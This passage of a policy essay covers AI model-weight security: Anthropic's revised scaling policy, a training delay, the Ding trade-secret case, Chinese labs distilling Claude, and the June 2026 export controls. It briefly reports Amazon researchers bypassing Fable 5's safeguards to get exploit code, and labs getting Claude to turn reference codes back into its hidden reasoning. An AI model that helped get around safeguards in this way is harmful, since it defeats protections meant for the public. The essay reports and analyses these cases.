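That update never came. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections. For models that can automate the work of top research teams, it recommends that developers protect their weights even against groups backed by the leading states, which it expects to require roughly RAND's SL4. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot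 commit to following" these recommendations "unilaterally".

For its own models at that stage, Anthropic promises to do ambitious security research, monitor its internal AI development closely and publish reports on the risks. Even the recommendation for the whole industry is one level below what RAND prescribes against top-priority operations.

Anthropic kept this arrangement in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, but narrowed the definition of the models it applies to. Under the new definition, a model doesn't count as automating research if overall AI progress stays steady, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. The company also used to share its complete risk reports with all staff who hold its regular clearance, but now guarantees access only to at least 200 employees, partly because the company is growing. Amodei described the same need-to-know approach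 to Patel in 2023.

#### The case for the change

Anthropic argues that the danger from AI depends on every developer. If one company stops to improve its security while the others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the company that stopped can no longer do safety research at the frontier or influence the industry. Amodei adds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

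The argument is stronger for security against states than for most safety measures. RAND expected the missing defences to take about five years, and Gekker and colleagues concluded that no company could handle the threat alone. A company that refused to train its next model until it was safe from every state might therefore wait for years while its competitors continued. Anthropic would probably have broken or rewritten the old promise eventually, and rewriting it in advance is more honest.

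#### The case against it

The old policy had force because Anthropic could not train a model it failed to secure. Anthropic calls the new security goals "not hard commitments" and grades its own progress. It acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it would have to stop while careless competitors continued, had "not yet arisen", so it gave up the constraint before finding out how much of a disadvantage it would be. Every other lab could use the same argument, and then none would be the first to accept such a constraint.

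Anthropic has retained some conditional promises. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a model that automates AI research, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. It will also delay if all its competitors have strong safety measures and its own are worse. But leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic will seldom be able to show that its lead is large enough.

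The old promise was also less binding than it looked, because Anthropic could change the policy whenever its board agreed, and had already narrowed the list of attackers twice. But it was the only promise that covered states targeting Anthropic specifically, and the critics are right that no equally strong promise has replaced it.

#### The goals that replaced it

Anthropic's current goals are in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, last updated on 19 October 2026. The main security goal is to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements by 1 July 2027. In October the company added the physical security of data centres to the list because it is building more of its own. By 1 January 2027, it aims to have central records of all its critical AI development, which AI will search for signs of intruders or suspicious behaviour by staff. So Anthropic is working on the insider threat, much of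 which it excluded from ASL-3.

Anthropic thinks its models could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, months before its main security goal is due. Its list of goals it expects to have met by that point does not include the broad security improvements.

The company has also tested something like the isolated network that the SL5 Task Force recommends. In May 2026 it postponed the first phase of this work from 15 May to 30 September so that the same people could work on its broader improvements. It said then that it doubted isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments, without the matching physical security, and used them to test how much productivity would suffer. It plans to run some models in isolated environments soon.

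A second project checks that the answers Anthropic's systems send out come from a particular set of weights. This could make it harder for an intruder to smuggle out data disguised as ordinary answers, which a limit on outgoing traffic must still let through to customers.

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company concluded in early April that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because its newest model was valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. It temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. It also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default and reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data.

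In July 2023, Anthropic said it was introducing two-party control, which was supposed to abolish standing access. The 2026 figure suggests that this design took years to put into practice. It doesn't prove that any employee could still reach the weights alone, because it includes automated accounts and systems that hold only customer data.

### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he wrote that the delay was "primarily" to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend. The next generation needed a higher standard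 of both than Anthropic had at the time. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei said no specific security incident had prompted the decision.

*Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) also describes the essay's more specific ideas about theft. Anthropic is replacing software from other companies with its own code to make its weights harder to steal. This removes suppliers that an attacker could compromise, but fewer outsiders will check the new code for flaws. Amodei also wants auditors to use simulated cyberattacks to test how well labs protect their weights. Such tests could help settle disputes like the one over Anthropic's SL3 grade.

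Six weeks is far too short to build defences against a determined state. It may be enough to fix known weaknesses, but that would help mainly against attackers Anthropic already claims to stop. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had simply reached a natural gap between training runs, which outsiders cannot easily check. If the delay is genuine, Anthropic has voluntarily made training wait for security, as its old policy would have required in some circumstances. In the passage announcing the delay, Amodei did not say which attackers the higher standard is supposed to stop.

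## What stolen weights would give China

People often use Amodei's warning to support a larger argument about China, which runs roughly like this:

1. China's government will want the best American models enough to make stealing them a top priority.
2. The stolen weights would let it use those models much as their developers do.
3. The American lead in AI would then shrink, leaving less time to make advanced AI safe.
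4. American labs therefore need much stronger security, and they need the government's help to get it.

Amodei warned in 2023 that a state that tried hard enough could steal Anthropic's model weights. His warning doesn't show that China will try that hard, or that the weights would be worth the effort.

### Aschenbrenner's case

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most forceful version of the argument in *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. He imagines that an American lab has built a model that can do AI research by itself, and that China steals it just before automated research greatly speeds up progress. China could then automate its own research, even if its labs had been far behind. Both countries would race, and neither could risk stopping for safety. He argues that the United States could spend an extra six months making sure its systems behave as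 intended if it led by one or two years, but not if it led by only one or two months.

Aschenbrenner also thinks China may be able to build data centres faster than the United States, in which case matching American models might be enough for China to win. Because strong security takes years to build, a lab that starts late would have to choose between halting its work and letting China have it.

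The essay does not name Amodei, but it cites a similar estimate from an unnamed "high-level security expert". The expert thought China could probably steal the weights if doing so was its "#1 priority", even after a private crash programme to protect them, and that only something like a government project could bring the chance below 10%. This estimate is bleaker than Amodei's warning because it assumes defences that nobody has built yet.

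### Whether China's government directs the thefts

In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought China's leaders probably did not yet take human-level AI seriously enough to make extreme efforts to steal it, and he called this a "saving grace". He cited the arrest of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, as evidence of more ordinary espionage, and considered it "probably just the tip of the iceberg".

Ding joined Google in 2019 and began taking files three years later, when a young Chinese technology company was courting him, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He took thousands of pages about the chips and software that Google's data centres use to train large AI models. He pasted the material into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account.

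In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The Justice Department announced in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* that he had acted for the benefit of the People's Republic of China. But on 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts and let the trade-secret counts stand.

The prosecution had to show that Ding knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit from the theft, and the evidence did not establish this. Chhabria had ruled earlier, as Courthouse News reported, that the law does not require a foreign government to have sponsored the theft, or the thief to have handed anything over. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes Chhabria's finding that nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China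 were affiliated with the government. The evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding hoped to "make money off the Chinese government".

On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, as Miller (2026) reports in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Ding is appealing, but in October the State Department sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

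The Ding case is good evidence that one employee can take a great deal from a well-defended company. It is poor evidence that China's government directs such thefts, and the January verdict is now out of date as support for that claim. The case doesn't show that the government stays out of them either, because prosecutors mostly catch careless thieves. Chhabria called this theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, a description that doesn't fit RAND's thousand-person operation.

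State espionage against technology companies can be much more competent. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on people who abused Claude, describes a group that the company links to the Russian state. The group stole a complete software kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the product was built. So at least one state already steals AI-related technology when it has an obvious military use. It is still unclear whether China gives a general-purpose model like Claude the same priority.

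### What a thief could do with the weights

A thief needs chips to run the stolen model, but perhaps not many. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 25 of them could hold a 2-terabyte model, and 32 would leave some memory free for running it. Any serious intelligence service could get 32 chips, by smuggling if necessary.

Automating research would take far more chips. Suppose each copy of the model runs on 32 chips and can do 50 tasks at once. Doing 10,000 tasks would take 200 copies and 6,400 chips, which a large Chinese company could spare. Doing a million would take 640,000 chips, and American export controls would then matter a great deal. China could therefore steal the model and still be unable to use it on the scale its developer can.

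The thief also needs software that fits the model's layers together and spreads the calculation over many chips. If the code was written for Google's or Amazon's own chips, the thief would have to rewrite it for others. Writing such software takes skill, but Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek already do it for their own models. China is much better placed to use stolen weights than North Korea.

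The weights don't contain the methods for building the next model. A thief can adapt a stolen model with further training, but it will be out of date within a year or two. Aschenbrenner accepted this, and wrote that stealing GPT-4, then OpenAI's best-known model, would not help China much without the methods behind it.

He thought algorithmic secrets mattered more in 2024 because a lab can use them in every later training run. He estimated that better methods made computing power go about 3.2 times further each year, or 100 times further over four years. He thought export controls perhaps tripled Chinese labs' computing costs, so by his figures about one year of leaked methods would cancel out the controls. He also expected labs to run out of useful training text, and thought the ways around this were among the secrets they were about to discover.

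Once a model can do AI research, whoever holds its weights can use it to rediscover the methods. Anthropic thinks its models could reach roughly that point in early 2027, so weights are a more valuable target now than when Aschenbrenner wrote.

### Copying abilities without a break-in

A lab can also get some of Claude's abilities by distillation, which means training a new model on Claude's answers to a very large number of questions. Claude's step-by-step reasoning is the most valuable part of those answers because it helps the new model on tasks the questions didn't cover.

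Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. According to its September report, Chinese labs get around this through proxy services, which open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards. The company accused seven labs based in China and gave totals for five of them.

| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July |
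| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The totals cover different periods, so they are a poor guide to each campaign's intensity. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, around half of Alibaba's average if Alibaba's figure covers three full months. Not every exchange becomes training data. Moonshot passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as coming from its own Kimi model, while Zhipu used many of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Anthropic also accused SenseTime of buying transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax of running a proxy service through a shell company.

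In June, Anthropic had told US senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts to make nearly 29 million exchanges since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). The total of 151 million covers a partly overlapping period. Either the campaign grew much larger over the summer, or Anthropic later traced more of the traffic to Alibaba.

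Anthropic tries to make copying harder by showing users a summary of Claude's reasoning and a reference code for the full text. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the codes, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the reasoning. Other defences have worked better. Zhipu's staff gave up trying to copy the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's top generally available model, and switched to older or rival models that they thought had weaker safeguards.

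Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it offers only to selected organisations. Distillation gives a lab an imperfect copy of a model that is already on sale. Stealing weights would add most for restricted models like these two, because a break-in could give the lab an exact copy of a model that isn't on sale.

#### The Chinese response

China's Ministry of Commerce called similar accusations by US agencies groundless on 9 September, the day before Anthropic's report appeared. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, quote a ministry spokesperson who called distillation a common, neutral technique that American companies also use. Alibaba had not answered the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when the newspaper covered the June accusation. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation'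 claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, instead quote Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, who said the Americans were trying to "kick away the ladder".

Distillation is an ordinary method, as the ministry says and Anthropic accepts in its report. But the ministry's defence of the technique does not address Anthropic's complaint about fake accounts, stolen cards and copying without permission. Anthropic, though, has a commercial interest in the accusation, and outsiders can't check how it traced the accounts.

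Amodei says an authoritarian state backs these operations, but the September report accuses companies, and some of its details fit badly with close state control. According to Anthropic, Moonshot passed on a request from a user probably linked to the Chinese army to analyse surveillance footage. DeepSeek passed on requests from engineers building a case system for a Chinese police bureau. If Chinese security services had directed these campaigns, they would presumably not have let such material reach an American company.

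### How much of the lead is at stake

Stolen weights would give China less the faster its labs can catch up by legal or semi-legal means. In a July 2026 post for Anthropic, Amodei wrote that distillation can bring China's best models to "within a few months" of America's. Tech Brew's *Anthropic’s top models are back* reported the same month that a Chinese model had matched a top American one on key cybersecurity benchmarks. Many of the Chinese models have open weights, so anyone can download them.

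If Chinese labs are six months behind, stealing the best American model on the day it is finished gains China six months at most, because its own labs would build something as good in that time anyway. A single theft of an ordinary model is therefore worth little more than the existing gap, and China would have to keep stealing to stay level.

Aschenbrenner's argument holds despite the narrow gap between today's models, but only for a model that speeds up research, and only if China has enough chips to use it fully. If such a model tripled the pace of progress for whoever had it, the American lab would make 18 months of progress at the old pace in the six months before China built its own. A theft on the first day would wipe out that whole head start.

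The lead's effect on safety is less clear. A lead helps only if the lab uses the extra time to be careful, and competition from other American labs may prevent this even if China is far behind. Anthropic's six-week delay in November 2026 would use up almost a quarter of a six-month lead over China. If leads are this short, losing one means losing less time, but the remaining weeks are harder to replace.

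### Stronger locks or open models

Aschenbrenner admits that strict security would slow American labs down, but argues that keeping 90% of their speed is better than losing their whole advantage to theft. He is assuming that thieves would otherwise take everything. On the figures above, a lab that slows down by 10% for two years loses 2.4 months of progress. To justify that delay, the security would have to cut the chance of losing a six-month lead by 40 percentage points, or the chance of losing an 18-month lead by about 13 points. So the case for security this strict is weak for most models now on sale and much stronger for models that can automate research.

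Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, drew the opposite conclusion from similar facts. In his July 2024 letter *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, he argued that America's adversaries are good at espionage, that stealing models is fairly easy, and that most technology companies are far from being able to make it harder. He therefore expected that a few big companies and hostile states would have closed models, while start-ups and universities would not. He wanted American companies to publish their models and stay ahead by improving them faster.

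Zuckerberg's argument that China will get the weights anyway has some force, but it applies only to attackers who can steal them. Security that fails against China may still stop a criminal gang or a terrorist group, and publishing the weights removes that protection. It also makes China's access certain, when theft is only a possibility. His conclusion is most convincing for models that could not help anyone do great harm. Meta also stood to gain if other companies built on its models, just as Anthropic gains from selling access to closed ones.

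Amodei does not want to ban open-weight models. In the July 2026 post he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good, and said that his main fear, that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI, does not depend on whether China publishes its models. A model trained in secret for the Chinese army might be the most dangerous of all. He proposed restricting chip sales, cracking down on large-scale distillation, and testing all sufficiently capable models before release, whether open or closed. His proposals did not include protecting American weights from theft. This omission suggests that he considers chips the more important bottleneck, though he was answering a question about open models and had not necessarily changed his mind about theft.

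Many technology companies had just signed an open letter in support of open weights. Amodei agreed that open-weight models increase competition and give customers more control. But he doubted the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he said, making a dangerous virus might become quick while protecting a population from it would still take years. His objection applies much less well to computer security, where many defenders themselves want wide access.

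### The restrictions of June 2026

In June 2026, the US government briefly put two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under export controls that concerned who could use them, not stolen weights. Anthropic had released the models on 9 June. Three days later, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

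The order came after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could reproduce that code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. That makes Amazon's finding look minor, though Anthropic was judging its own product.

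*White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one unnamed source who said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) adds that the basis for the suspicion was unclear, and that Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with the company.

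Even if the suspicion was correct, using a model is different from having its weights. Anthropic could end a foreign group's access by switching the model off. If the group had stolen the weights, its copy would have kept running, and switching the model off would have hurt only Anthropic's customers. Better filters would not have helped either. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, and much of the difference between them lies in separate systems that block dangerous requests. A thief who copied Fable's weights could run the model without those systems.

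Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the order, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised the letter and argued that the government had set a precedent against American models doing defensive security research. Other researchers noted that Chinese developers and government-backed hackers were unlikely to give up similar tools. These are strong objections to controlling useful models as if they were weapons. They are weaker objections to guarding the weights, since a company can protect those and still let defenders use the model.

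The restrictions lasted less than three weeks. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with a new filter that Anthropic says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models, share information about misuse, and put staff and computing power into joint research. Its only promise that might be relevant to stolen weights was to work towards a voluntary industry standard for security and evaluation.
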